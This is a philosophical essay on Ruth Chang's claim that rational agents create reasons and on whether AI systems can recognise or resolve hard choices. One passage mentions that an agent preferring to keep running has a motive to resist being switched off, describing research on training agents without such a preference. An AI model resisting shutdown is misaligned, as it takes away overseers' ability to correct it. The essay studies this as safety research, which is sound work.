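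Chang can say that the Samaritan is free in responding to his reasons, and that people have a further freedom to create some of their own. But then the fact that people are free doesn't show that they create reasons. She can still say that the further freedom would be good to have, and she ends her 2020 paper by suggesting that an attractive view of rational agency is a reason to take the power to create reasons seriously. Earlier in that paper, though, she objects to Raz's view that normative powers exist because it is good to have them: "The goodness of something does not entail its existence."

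## Could there be an agent that never creates a reason?

Even if Chang has answered her critics, and the woman who committed to the trapeze did give herself more reason to join the circus, someone who could never create a reason might still be a rational agent. Chang's main argument for making created reasons central to rational agency comes at the end of *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* and starts from how people come to face one choice rather than another.

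### The argument from choice situations

A student lying on her couch with a philosophy paper could read on or get a coffee. She could also fold her socks, send money to Oxfam, or fly somewhere to help malnourished children. On what Chang calls the one-tier approach, the reasons for all of these actions count at once, so saving lives would always beat reading philosophy. Chang finds this approach in Jeremy Bentham and suspects that it lies behind Peter Singer's arguments for giving away most of one's wealth. She thinks it is too demanding, because it would make people irrational all the time.

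Most philosophers therefore hold that people choose within what she calls a well-formed choice situation, which has limited circumstances, a few options and a fairly clear set of things that matter. If what matters is the student's homework, the student is choosing between reading on and getting a coffee. If it is other people's suffering, the choice is between a cheque to Oxfam and a plane ticket. If it is having fun, the choice is between a film and a party.

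Chang's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Rational agents choose within well-formed choice situations.
2. To justify a choice to others, an agent also has to be justified in being in that choice situation. The student can't defend getting a coffee while others suffer unless she can defend facing a choice in which helping them isn't an option.
3. Habits and past decisions can make a situation salient, but they can't justify being in it, because the agent can step back and ask whether she should be.
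4. The given reasons that bear on this question come from values such as autonomy, well-being and meaning in life. They make several situations eligible and favour none of these over the others.
5. So if all reasons are given, the agent can only say that she had sufficient reason to be in any of the eligible situations and just chose this one.
6. Over a lifetime, nothing would then explain why she should have faced this series of choices rather than another.
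7. Rational agents have more control over their lives than that.
8. So agents can create reasons to be in one choice situation rather than another.

To illustrate the sixth step, Chang imagines a large AI machine that randomly selects one eligible choice situation for every person at every moment. The Passivist View is compatible with such a machine, and Chang concludes that on this view "Rational life is one very large toss-up." On the Activist View, the student can create a reason to be in the homework situation, which then gives her most reason to be in it. A friend with the same given reasons might create a reason to have fun instead. Over the years, the student becomes a nerd and her friend a party animal, and each has justified the life she leads.

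### What does the machine take away?

The machine is disturbing partly because it takes a decision away from people. A Passivist can object to that too. Chang counts autonomy among the values that make choice situations eligible, and autonomy is a source of given reasons. So people may have a given reason to select their own situations instead of leaving the selection to a machine. If the student puts down her paper and calls some friends, she has made the selection herself, even if she had no more reason to call them than to read on.

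Chang could reply that the student still can't justify calling her friends rather than reading on. But that objection is about justification, whereas the machine seemed to reveal a lack of control. And if the student has sufficient reason to be in the homework situation, she can answer a critic who says she ought to be helping the hungry. She lacks only a reason to prefer her situation to the other eligible ones. Chang herself writes that justifying a choice situation takes "most or perhaps sufficient reason". If sufficient reason is enough, the Passivist has already met the demand for justification.

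Created reasons don't remove the toss-up either. No reason guides a commitment, so nothing favours the student's becoming a nerd until she has committed to it. A second machine could randomly trigger commitments in people's heads. Chang would presumably say that these commitments were not the people's own acts of will. A Passivist can likewise say that people who pick their own situations are doing something the first machine would have prevented.

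There is also a threat of regress. When the student asks which situation to be in, she compares homework, charity and fun, and leaves out learning Greek or moving to Peru. This is another choice among limited options, so she seems to need a justification for facing it too. Chang points out that choosing a situation needn't involve explicit deliberation. This spares the student an endless series of deliberations, but she would still need a justification at every level. If sufficient reason can stop the regress at some level, it is unclear why it couldn't have been enough for the homework situation.

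Much of the argument's force comes from adding up choices over a lifetime. But Chang thinks most people can pick their dinners, and although a lifetime of dinners adds up to a diet that no reason fully explains, nobody's agency seems to suffer. The worry is more serious when the choices determine whether someone spends her life on Wall Street or in famine relief. Even here, given reasons explain a good deal. Chang cites T. M. Scanlon's remark that a good friend gives priority to a friend's needs, and notes that a Passivist could use such ideas to explain why people should be in some situations and not others. A mother has most reason to be thinking about soccer practice when her child is waiting there. But her duties as a mother don't explain why she became one, and Chang's question is hardest to dismiss at points like that.

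### An agent or an author?

Chang argues that rational agents have more control over their lives than the machine would allow, but the constitutive claim requires the stronger premise that nothing without this control is a rational agent.

Consider a woman who lives under the machine and can't create reasons. At noon it puts her in a situation where she can read or get a coffee, and she reads because she sees that she won't finish by evening otherwise. An hour later it puts her in one where she can go to a film or a party, and she goes to the party because her friends will be there. She recognises what favours each option and responds to it, and when she gets this wrong, others can fairly criticise her. She has very little say in what her life is about. Much the same is true of a conscript whose sergeant plans his day, and we can call him a rational agent without first finding out whether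 he can create reasons.

So even if the argument succeeds, it seems to be about what people need to author their own lives. Some of Chang's wording fits this reading. She concludes that only her view can explain how people are justified in "crafting ourselves into the distinctive rational agents we are". An agent who can't do this may be less distinctive but still fully an agent.

In *3 Dogmas of Normativity* (2022), Chang describes rationality as "centrally an active capacity", but a capacity can be central to rationality without being necessary for it. She suggests that philosophers accept the Passivist View because they treat normativity like science, where people discover truths rather than make them. This could explain why philosophers overlooked created reasons, but it doesn't show that a being whose reasons were all given would not be a rational agent.

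### Animals, children and drifters

A dog digging under a fence to reach a rabbit will change direction when it hits a root. It is a goal-directed agent, and on many views it acts intentionally. It can do this without creating any reasons, so creating reasons isn't constitutive of goal-directed or intentional agency. Swanepoel and Corks would therefore have to restrict their claim to a more demanding kind of agency.

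Chang's claim is about rational agents, and she could say that the dog isn't one because it doesn't respond to normative reasons as such. But a Passivist would give the same explanation. The dog might also pass Chang's own test. She allows that an agent can create reasons without having the concept of a reason, and that committing can involve treating some considerations as more important than others. A dog that leaves its food to stay beside a sick owner seems to do something similar. If this isn't commitment, Chang needs to say what is missing.

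Young children are a harder case. A four-year-old who stops pulling a cat's tail because it hurts the cat has responded to a normative reason. She may also be devoted to dinosaurs, but this could be a strong liking rather than a commitment that creates reasons. If children can respond to reasons before they can create them, they go through a stage that the constitutive claim rules out. Chang could say that they are still becoming rational agents, though it seems more natural to say that they already are rational agents in a modest way. Psychologists would find it hard to establish whether this stage exists, because a liking and a commitment can look the same from the outside.

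Adults who drift show that an agent doesn't have to use the power to create reasons. In a TED talk quoted in *Two Powerful Picks on Choice* (2017), Chang describes drifters as people who "don't exercise their normative powers in hard choices", and says that she drifted into being a lawyer. Her profile in *Featured Philosopher* (2015) mentions her work on a death penalty case and several malpractice cases, and it is hard to see how anyone could do such work without constantly recognising and responding to reasons. Chang would agree, since she describes drifters as having normative powers that they don't exercise.

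It is very hard to believe that an unused power to create reasons could decide whether someone is a rational agent. Suppose twins drift through every hard choice of their lives, though one of them could have committed to something and the other couldn't. They face the same choices, have the same reasons, respond to them in the same way and make the same mistakes. If the power to create reasons is constitutive of rational agency, only the twin who could have committed was ever a rational agent.

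An unused power sometimes affects what a person is responsible for. A strong swimmer who watches a child drown is to blame in a way that someone who can't swim is not. Perhaps the twin who could have committed is likewise responsible for her aimless life, while her sister is merely unfortunate. But this difference doesn't stop either twin from being a rational agent.

It is also unclear what it takes to have the power to create reasons. Kathryn Lindeman, writing in the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* (2017), uses Barbara Vetter's distinction between two kinds of disposition. A thing is breakable if it would break in even one condition, but it is fragile only if it would break in sufficiently many. Suppose a lifelong drifter would commit herself to something only if her brother fell gravely ill, and he never does. If the power to create reasons is like breakability, she has it. If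 it is like fragility, she probably doesn't, and the constitutive claim implies that she isn't a rational agent. To avoid this result, Chang needs the power to be like breakability, but then something can be central to a person's agency even though she never does it and would do it only in one unlikely emergency.

### Agents whose reasons never run out

An agent who, by luck, never meets a tie could still have the power to create reasons. The case is different if her reasons could never run out in the way Chang's view requires. Chang accepts that the will has no room to create reasons if every reason has an exactly measurable strength. People whose reasons were all like this would compare their options as a grocer compares weights, and pick when two came out equal. They could not create a reason in any choice they faced. Chang might say that they still have the power, because they could use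 it if their reasons were different. Their rational agency would then depend on what they would do with reasons they will never have. Or she might deny that they are rational agents, even if they never make a mistake about what they have reason to do.

An agent with one overriding end raises a similar problem. Suppose that desires provide reasons and that a doctor has only one basic desire, to save as many lives as possible. Of any two plans, either one will save more people or both will save the same number, in which case she can pick. She doesn't need Chang's choice situations either. The one-tier approach would make most people irrational, but it suits her. She can't think about every possible action, but she can use her end to judge when to look for more options and when to stop.

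Chang could object that a doctor who cares nothing for friendship or music is not a good example of a rational agent. If values provide reasons regardless of what a person wants, this criticism is fair. But her fault is that she ignores given reasons, and a Passivist can say so too. If she began to respond to these reasons, they would sometimes run out, and she would face the same hard choices as everyone else. At most, then, the need for created reasons applies to agents like human beings, who care about many things that can't be measured on one scale.

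### Korsgaard, Velleman and the shmagent

Other philosophers have made more ambitious claims about what is constitutive of agency. *The Constitution of Constitutivism* (Leffler 2019) roughly defines constitutivism as the view that features constitutive of agency explain why reasons, values or moral norms have normative force. Christine Korsgaard thinks people constitute themselves as agents by acting, and that practical norms are standards for doing this well. David Velleman thinks agents aim to understand themselves, and so tend to do what makes sense to them.

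Korsgaard and Velleman find these features in actions generally. Korsgaard can say that even a shopper who picks a can of soup is constituting herself as an agent. Chang can't defend her claim this way, because she accepts that people sometimes pick or drift, and that they create no reasons when they do.

Velleman's view suggests another way to break a tie. The woman choosing between philosophy and the circus might realise that joining the circus would make better sense of the life she has led so far. Her aim of understanding herself would then favour the circus without any act of will. If both careers made equally good sense of her life, the tie would remain.

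Constitutivists have to explain how anyone can be a bad agent. Peter Railton pointed out that a metal with atomic number 82 isn't defective gold, because it isn't gold. If meeting a standard makes someone an agent, then a person who falls short of it seems to be no agent at all, rather than a bad one. The usual answer is that people can meet the standard to a greater or lesser degree. Korsgaard compares an agent to a house, which gets worse as its walls crack and crumbles into a heap of bricks if enough cracks appear.

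Lindeman objects that the cracks cause the house to collapse, and that being a very bad house isn't the same as not being a house. If a witch conjured a wind that held the walls in place, the house would still be there, however bad it was. Marriage is an even clearer example. A neglectful husband is a bad spouse, but neglect alone doesn't end a marriage, which takes a divorce or a death.

This suggests a more modest version of Chang's claim. Creating reasons might make someone a better rational agent without being what makes her one, just as kindness makes someone a better spouse. Drifters would then be rational agents who fall short in some way. Since Chang thinks drifting can be a rational response to a hard choice, she would have to explain what they fall short of.

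David Enoch objects that constitutivism doesn't show why anyone has to care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without whatever aim is supposed to constitute agency. When Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it can't act without aiming to constitute itself, the shmagent asks why it should act and says it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. The rules of chess bind people only if they have a reason to play chess. Enoch argues that the standards of agency likewise bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that constitutivists can't derive this reason from the standards themselves.

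In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), Ferrero replies that a chess player can stop and ask whether the game is worth playing, but nobody can step outside agency to ask whether it is worthwhile, because asking for reasons and weighing them are things that agents do. People can stop being agents, for example by falling asleep, but someone deciding whether to do so is still exercising agency. A shmagent that takes part in the philosophical argument is therefore already an agent.

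In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch considers how far his challenge depends on the details of particular constitutivist views. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Matthew Silverstein argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection because both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's norms comes from. In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), Hille Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

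Chang isn't trying to derive norms from the nature of agency, so Enoch's objection doesn't apply to her directly, but a variation on it does. Imagine a woman who responds to her reasons, explains them to other people and asks for theirs, but always picks when her reasons run out. If Chang tells her that rational agents can create reasons, she can ask why she should want to be one. Ferrero's reply to the shmagent doesn't work here, because the woman can ask this question and think carefully about the answer without creating any reasons.

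She already counts as a full-fledged agent on the general description that Ferrero thinks all constitutivists accept, which requires her to shape her conduct in response to reasons and to ask for and give reasons. She also has the beliefs, desires and principle of instrumental rationality on which Leffler builds his own constitutivism. Chang could still refuse to call her a rational agent, but this would matter only if she lacked something else that people care about in rational agents.

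### Do gaps in our reasons tell us what agents are?

Elson argues that Raz and Chang both infer too much about agency from the fact that one option is often neither better nor worse than another, nor exactly as good. Raz infers that the will has to choose when reason doesn't settle the matter, and Chang infers that agents may be able to create reasons. Elson thinks a small amendment to the usual view is enough: rational people normally do what they take themselves to have most reason to do, but it is often indeterminate what that is.

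He gives the example of someone who walks past a row of men, each a millimetre taller than the last, and has to say whether each one is tall. Her answers have to change from "no" to "yes" somewhere among the borderline cases, and nobody can fault her for changing at one man rather than the next. Similarly, if it is indeterminate which of two houses is better, a buyer can take either, and no critic can truly say that she ought to have bought the other. She has done as well as she could without needing a power to create reasons.

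Elson made this argument in response to Chang's earlier claims about deliberation, but it also bears on choice situations. If it is indeterminate whether the student should study or see her friends, she can do either. Chang would reply that people care far more about how their lives go than about the height at which they start calling men tall. Elson can agree, because if desires provide reasons, people can still influence their reasons by changing what they want.

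This kind of influence has fewer limits than the power Chang describes. Suppose a smoker has most reason to quit but keeps picturing how horrible withdrawal will be, until she would much rather go on smoking. Elson thinks she shouldn't have done this but may now have most reason to smoke. On Chang's view, a created reason could never have overturned her given reasons to quit. Changing one's desires is also much less predictable than creating a reason at will. Someone who moves to the countryside hoping to develop a taste for rural life may end up hating the commute.

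Elson's amendment works only if the gaps are a kind of vagueness, and he says he isn't offering a rigorous defence of that view. If two careers are instead on a par or incomparable, neither is better, so there is no vagueness about which is better. But Elson's conclusion that agents don't need to create reasons doesn't depend on vagueness. Raz, who thinks the options are incomparable, can accept that conclusion too. A rational agent needs some way to act when her reasons run out. To show that the agent must be able to create a reason, Chang would have to rule out every other way of acting at that point, but she accepts that a rational agent can drift.

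## Can artificial systems recognise and resolve a tie?

Swanepoel and Corks's argument that AI lacks a hallmark of agency runs roughly as follows:

1. Making decisions is part of being an agent.
2. An agent sometimes has equal reasons for two options. She can then pick one, go over her reasons again, or will a consideration to be her reason.
3. The ability to will a reason is part of deciding as an agent does.
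4. AI systems break ties by using logic, doing further calculations, following an arbitrary rule or drawing a random number.
5. None of these amounts to willing a reason.
6. So AI systems lack this feature of agency.

All the doubts about whether agency requires created reasons apply to the third step. But machines might be unable to create reasons even if agency doesn't require it, so the last steps should be considered separately.

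### How software breaks ties

Swanepoel and Corks concentrate on ensemble classifiers. Several differently trained neural networks each assign the same input to a category, and the category with the most votes wins. With two categories, such as benign and cancerous tumours, an odd number of networks prevents ties. With more categories, ties are harder to avoid. For example, ten networks classifying the same photograph might cast four votes for "dog", four for "cat" and two for "raccoon".

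A program can use further evidence to break a tie between "cat" and "dog". If the training photographs included more dogs than cats, it can return "dog". It can also compare the networks' confidence scores, or find the training photograph that most resembles the new one. If that fails, it can follow an arbitrary rule, such as using the answer from the network with the lowest index number. Ordinary software does much the same. Python's built-in `max` function returns the first of the largest items in a list if several are equally large.

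As a last resort, a program can break a tie with a random number. Swanepoel and Corks distinguish this from using an arbitrary rule, which gives the same result every time. But most programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, so rerunning the program with the same seed also gives the same result.

Language models add another method. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes the usual ways of using these probabilities to pick a token. Suppose a model gives "circus" a probability of 50%, "philosophy" 40% and "law" 10%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "circus". Other methods draw at random. Halving the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the draw is spread, changes the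 chances to about 60%, 38% and 2%. Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most probable tokens, so with k = 2 the chances are about 56% for "circus" and 44% for "philosophy". Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold.

These percentages measure how likely each word is to come next, not how strong the reasons are for each career, so even an exact 50–50 split wouldn't mean that the model had found a tie between reasons.

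### Why this isn't supposed to count

Further evidence doesn't really break a tie. If the proportion of dogs in the training data makes "dog" more likely, the evidence as a whole already favoured "dog", and the votes didn't reflect all of it. An index rule or a random draw does break the tie, but this is the machine equivalent of picking. Swanepoel and Corks set both aside for important choices because they agree with Chang that people shouldn't just pick an option when a lot is at stake.

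Classifiers are a poor test of Chang's idea, though. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question about what to believe, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's will. A doctor whose evidence is evenly split should order another scan rather than commit to the tumour being benign. Chang's created reasons are reasons for action, so a classifier's failure to create a reason at a tied vote is no evidence of whether it lacks an ability that people have.

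Swanepoel and Corks's hiring example is better, because it involves an action. Two candidates from similar backgrounds are both a perfect fit for a job. A human manager can make one candidate's membership of a debating club her reason to hire him, and Swanepoel and Corks think this exercises her agency to the fullest, even if it looks arbitrary to an observer. But they describe the tie as one between equal reasons, and Chang denies that the will has anything to settle when options are exactly equal. The example fits her view only if the candidates are on a par. It is also awkward that the reason the manager creates holds only for her. The rejected candidate might well prefer a program that drew lots, since it would have given him an even chance.

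Suppose a program behaved outwardly as the manager does. At a tie, it would find a feature that only one candidate had, record it as a criterion, and give it weight in later ties. Swanepoel and Corks would presumably deny that the program had willed a reason. They appeal to Velleman's idea that agents try to make sense of themselves, which requires a sense of self, and they quote a philosopher who compares saying that a computer feels to saying that a planet flies. If that is why machines can't create reasons, the details of tie-breaking matter little to the argument. A machine with no self would fail the test however it broke ties, while using an index rule for trivial cases might not disqualify a machine that had one.

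### Does a single score rule out parity?

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more mathematical reason to think that machines can't resolve hard choices. Machine learning requires an objective function, which turns everything good or bad about a result into one number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. If apple pie and lemon sorbet get the same score, improving the pie with whipped cream must make it score higher than the sorbet. But if the desserts are on a par, the improved pie may still not be better than the sorbet. Goodman concludes that no objective function can represent such a choice, and that we shouldn't expect AI to resolve it.

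Goodman also objects to inverse reinforcement learning, a method that the computer scientist Stuart Russell favours for giving machines human values. A system using this method watches what people do and infers the reward function that would explain it. Goodman argues that people don't have such a function, partly because they create some of their reasons when they choose. If Chang is right, this does limit the method, but only because a system can't learn someone's reasons before the person has created them. Once the woman in Chang's example has committed to the trapeze, a system could start to learn from her behaviour that the thrill now counts for more with her, which wasn't true before she committed.

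Goodman's main example is fairness in a hiring algorithm. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. An algorithm that recommends all the qualified applicants and nobody else treats qualified men and women alike, which satisfies one definition of fairness. But it recommends 50% of the men and 30% of the women, which violates another. Goodman cites a survey of more than twenty definitions and a proof that three common conditions generally can't all hold at once. He thinks some of the definitions are on a par, so only people, as moral agents, can commit to one of them.

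The proof shows that designers have to give something up. It doesn't show that the definitions are on a par, because one could be better for hiring and another for medical screening. Even if they are on a par, it takes a separate argument to show that only people can commit to one.

Training a system on a scalar objective doesn't by itself prevent it from representing parity. Developers could train a model to label pairs of options "first better", "second better", "equal" or "on a par". The training would use a single number, the model's error rate, but that number would measure how well the model labels the pairs, not how good the options are. The argument from objective functions therefore infers too much about what a system can do from how developers train it.

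### Committing for us and committing at all

In the essay "Human in the Loop!" (2024), Chang proposes that machines should stop at a hard choice and wait for a person to decide. Some early classifiers did something similar by returning an error when votes tied, until critics objected. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she said that current systems assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and so force a ranking on hard choices. She thinks the fix will be expensive but necessary if AI is to share human values.

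Her interviewer suggested that such a machine would go wrong only in hard cases, which are the minority. Chang disagreed, and compared the machine to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor and marry a particular person. Neither is a bad choice, but a child who went along with everything would become her parents' version of herself.

Cherwell paraphrases Chang as saying that machines can't commit for us, however sophisticated they become. That is plausible, but the same limit applies to anyone else. On Chang's account, created reasons hold only for the agent who creates them, so neither a wise friend nor a machine that was as much a rational agent as any human being could commit for us.

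It doesn't follow that machines can't commit at all. That claim is about what machines are, and someone could reject it and still agree that nobody should let a machine choose their career. Even if machines can never commit, people might let them settle many hard choices by picking, as long as nobody cares much about having a say. Goodman conflates the two claims when he writes that delegating such decisions to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable", because if delegation were impossible, there would be nothing to forbid.

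Many of the choices people delegate aren't personal in the way a career is. When a donated liver becomes available, sharing it across a wider area gives sicker patients a chance but means the organ has to travel further. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating livers in the United States, identified those that no other policy beat on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among them. Once policymakers have chosen, a program can rank the patients for each liver without asking anyone. If people can commit in advance in this way, a fixed formula may record how they resolved a hard choice, and needn't be a sign that a machine has overlooked it.

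Other formulas have no such history. A self-driving car's planning software adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the trajectory with the best total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk. Yet the software can't ask its passengers whenever two trajectories are on a par, because they would have only a fraction of a second to answer.

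### The Identification Problem

The car and the livers are the main examples in Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), which he presented at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness in computing. He argues that AI agents can't tell when a choice is hard (the Identification Problem) and, even if they could, couldn't resolve it except by picking (the Resolution Problem). He calls two options "incommensurable" whenever neither is preferred and they aren't equal, so his hard choices include minor ones, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, where he thinks picking is fine.

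Systems with several objectives usually either combine them into a weighted sum or use Pareto optimisation. A weighted sum leaves no room for incommensurability, as Goodman noted. Pareto optimisation discards every option that another option beats on some objective without losing on any. Wang points out that two options can both survive this test for different reasons, so their survival doesn't show that the choice between them is hard. A shopper comparing three apples and four oranges with one apple and seven oranges might prefer one bundle, be indifferent, or find them incommensurable, and neither bundle dominates in any of these cases. By the same test, preventing a genocide doesn't dominate eating a slice of cake if getting cake is one of the objectives.

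Wang also considers entropy, a measure of how evenly a system spreads its probabilities. A 50–50 split between two actions has higher entropy than a 90–10 split. High entropy alone doesn't indicate a hard choice, because a system can also split its probabilities evenly when it lacks information or when the options are equal.

Wang thinks it matters whether machines can recognise a tie, mainly because people's values often don't have exact exchange rates. Experts could all agree on which values matter and also agree that no precise weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct. An engineer who has to supply a precise weighting then can't represent their view. Wang adds that we would distrust someone like Sartre's student who didn't find his choice hard, and that we may feel the same about machines. He admits, though, that people have long used ordinary software without expecting it to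 notice hard choices.

His remedy draws on Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible ways of ranking options to members of a jury. A system would contain several reward models, each with slightly different weights. If they all rank the same option highest, the system prefers it. If their rankings conflict, the system treats the choice as hard, whereas an ordinary ensemble would settle it by majority vote. A small improvement to one option often won't make every model rank it highest, so the system would pass the small improvement test.

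The remedy depends heavily on which jurors the designers choose. In the earlier example with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the jurors disagree about whether the improved A beats B. If the designers had allowed only weights from 0.48 to 0.52, every juror would have favoured the improved A. The system can classify a choice as hard only because someone has already decided which weightings are permissible.

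Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, a technique for making decisions when the right weights are unknown. He says that robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights and assumes that one weighting is correct, while his jury has separate members and no correct weighting. The first difference can disappear when there are two objectives and a weighted sum, because if the jurors at both ends of a range favour the same option, so does every weighting in between. The two methods would then flag the same choices, and we could tell only from the designers' interpretation whether the system had found ignorance or incommensurability.

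It is also unclear which systems face the Identification Problem. Wang says that all current AI agents do, but his argument concerns systems that optimise over explicit objectives. He grants that it may not apply directly to language models, which can describe a choice as hard and give reasons for each option. He replies that a language model only plays the role of a decision-maker, and that no study has shown that one can distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty or equality. That is a reason to withhold judgement about whether language models can make this distinction, rather than to conclude that they can't.

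### Agents trained to lack a preference

Elliott Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave as though their preferences had gaps. They wanted agents with no preference about how long they run, because an agent that prefers to keep running has a motive to resist being switched off. They weren't trying to reproduce hard choices. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), the agents move around small grids, collect coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown.

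The reward for each attempt depends on the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of that length. The reward shrinks if the agent keeps repeating the same run length over a series of attempts. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently whatever the run length, and to choose between lengths more or less at random.

Because the reward depends on a share, making the coins in the longer run more valuable doesn't make that run more rewarding. The lack of preference is therefore designed to persist despite small improvements to either option, which distinguishes a gap from indifference. The agents also support the objection to Goodman, since a single-number reward produced them.

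But the agents don't recognise a hard choice. The designers decided where the gap should be, it has nothing to do with values that are difficult to compare, and the agents pick when they reach it. The agents could also be described as having learned a complete ranking of whole series of attempts, which random choice serves well because the reward over a series is higher for variety than for repetition.

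### The Resolution Problem

To resolve a hard choice in Wang's sense, an agent must form a preference where it had none, through deliberation and without learning anything new. Tossing a coin doesn't count, and neither does dropping all but one of the jurors. If Sartre's student had decided through deliberation to join the Free French, he would have remade himself in the process. Wang thinks AI agents can't do this because they can't change their own objectives as people can.

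Resolving a choice in this sense is less than Chang asks for, because a system could solve the Resolution Problem without creating a reason. An agent who comes to prefer one option has changed her mind about what she wants, and Chang counts reasons that come from wants as given rather than created. Wang deliberately takes no position on where reasons come from. He thinks Chang's theory is the wrong standard for machines because no AI system responds to reasons.

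Wang treats the premise about objectives as a fact, while granting that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. He notes that some systems already modify their own reward functions to a limited extent. He discounts these systems because people design the higher-level procedures that govern the changes, and do so for their own purposes.

Agents built on language models challenge the premise more strongly. They combine a model with memory and planning software, and can set themselves goals, break these into steps and revise their plans. Voyager, for example, plays the video game Minecraft and proposes its own next task. Its developers wrote its overall aim into its instructions: to discover and accomplish as many different things as possible. That supports Wang about the top-level aim, but this aim is vague enough that Voyager has to make it more specific, much as someone who wants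 a good home has to work out what that would be. An agent of this kind could also store a note that safety matters more than speed on some project, and the note would shape its later actions without any change to the underlying model.

Keshet's 2026 paper gives Wang some support. Reasoning models generate several lines of argument and select among them. Keshet says the selection usually depends on which answer is most likely or most consistent, or on a scoring procedure someone else defined, and that the model never treats the alternatives as competing reasons. But this concerns how a model selects an answer, and it doesn't show that an agent with a memory couldn't revise its aims over a longer period.

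Wang says that resolving a hard choice requires only a change of objectives within certain bounds. If so, showing that people fixed the top level isn't enough. He would have to show that nothing below it counts as real deliberation. He doesn't say how real deliberation differs from a procedure that narrows the jury after comparing what each juror's favourite would lead to.

He is also unsure whether anyone should build machines that resolve hard choices. A system that can change its objectives might come to pursue harmful ones, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. But he also suggests that randomising partly releases an agent from accountability, because it cuts the causal link between the agent's internal states and what it does. If we ever want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, they may therefore have to resolve them. This argument seems doubtful, because someone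 who tosses a coin to choose between two patients is still accountable for deciding to toss it and for making sure that neither patient had the stronger claim.

### Is sampling choosing?

Keshet argues that language models can't be morally responsible because they can't commit. To commit, he thinks, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's output. Drawing the output at random makes it more varied but doesn't make the model its author.

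Keshet is clearly right that a random draw isn't a commitment, but sampling has little bearing on his conclusion. With greedy decoding, the same model gives the same answer to a given prompt every time, and Keshet wouldn't say that this made it an agent, or that people stop being agents if random brain activity triggers some of their movements. His case depends on whether anything means something to the model, and there he relies on the claim that models learn only statistical patterns in text. Developers now also train many models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. Next-word prediction is therefore an incomplete description of what shaped these models, though this doesn't show that they understand anything.

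List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does through states such as beliefs and goals. To find out whether a system meets these conditions, we should ask whether the best explanation of its behaviour includes them. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. She wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and she would still have raised it if her brain had been in a slightly different state, so the intention explains the vote better than any description of her neurons.

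The same approach lets List answer the objection that a computer only follows an algorithm. A complete description of a system's circuits may leave only one possible next step, while a description of its beliefs and goals leaves several. He thinks the second description is the one that matters for free will, in machines as in people. But he doesn't think every optimiser has free will. He wouldn't attribute it to a chess program, even though the program can be described as choosing the best move, because describing it as a function from positions to moves is simpler and works just as well.

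The philosopher Frank Martela applies List's conditions to two agents built on language models, Voyager and an imaginary assassin drone called Spitenik. In Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, a summary of his 2025 study, he says both seem to meet all three, because we can predict what they will do only by assuming they have goals and face alternatives. He calls this functional free will and doesn't claim that the agents are conscious.

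Keshet replies to this kind of argument that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it without making the beliefs meaningful to the system. List partly answers this by arguing that a successful explanation can be evidence of a real capacity without being what the capacity consists in. We believe in gravity for a similar reason, because it explains what we observe. But Martela's examples leave a lot open, since one system is fictional and the other plays a game.

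The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither thinks that free will requires randomness, and both allow that an agent could be free in a deterministic world. List also thinks that moral responsibility requires moral understanding as well as free will. The two sides disagree about whether agency needs an inner point of view.

If Keshet is right, machines of this kind can't create reasons because they can't mean anything, whatever they do at ties. Even if List and Martela are right, machines may not be able to create reasons, since an agent that picks at every tie can still meet all three of List's conditions. For example, it intends to take the left can, could have taken the right one, and takes the left one because of its intention.

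### Were our aims installed too?

Human aims have outside sources, since nobody chooses her own genes, first language or parents, yet people still commit to things. So the fact that people give machines their aims, which Wang and many others find significant, does not by itself show that machines cannot commit.

Wang replies that people are subject to outside influences, but usually not to the authority or purposes of a higher being. This makes the designer's purpose the crucial difference. A thought experiment Alfred Mele uses in the debate about free will and determinism can be adapted to test whether that difference matters. In Mele's case, a goddess assembles a zygote atom by atom because she has worked out that it will grow into a man who, thirty years later, will deliberate rationally and do something she wants done. Suppose instead that the goddess wanted a trapeze artist, and created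 a woman who would one day be torn between the circus and philosophy and commit to the thrill of the trapeze. Another woman has the same constitution and life, but came about by chance. If the second woman created a reason by committing, it is hard to see why the first didn't.

List similarly points out that courts judge responsibility by asking whether a defendant could choose and control what she did. They don't ask whether she controlled everything that formed her character, since nobody would pass that test. Chang doesn't require an uncaused will either. On her view no reason guides a commitment, but the commitment may still have a cause.

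A better reason to distinguish machines from people is that developers keep their power over a system after building it. They can retrain it, change its instructions or restore an earlier version. Parents can't do this to their children. If they could, and rewrote their daughter's commitments every night, we would doubt that the ones she woke up with were her own. But we would be doubting what her parents did overnight. If she changed her mind at lunch and put herself behind philosophy, the new commitment would be hers until they rewrote it.

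## What have experiments on machine choice measured?

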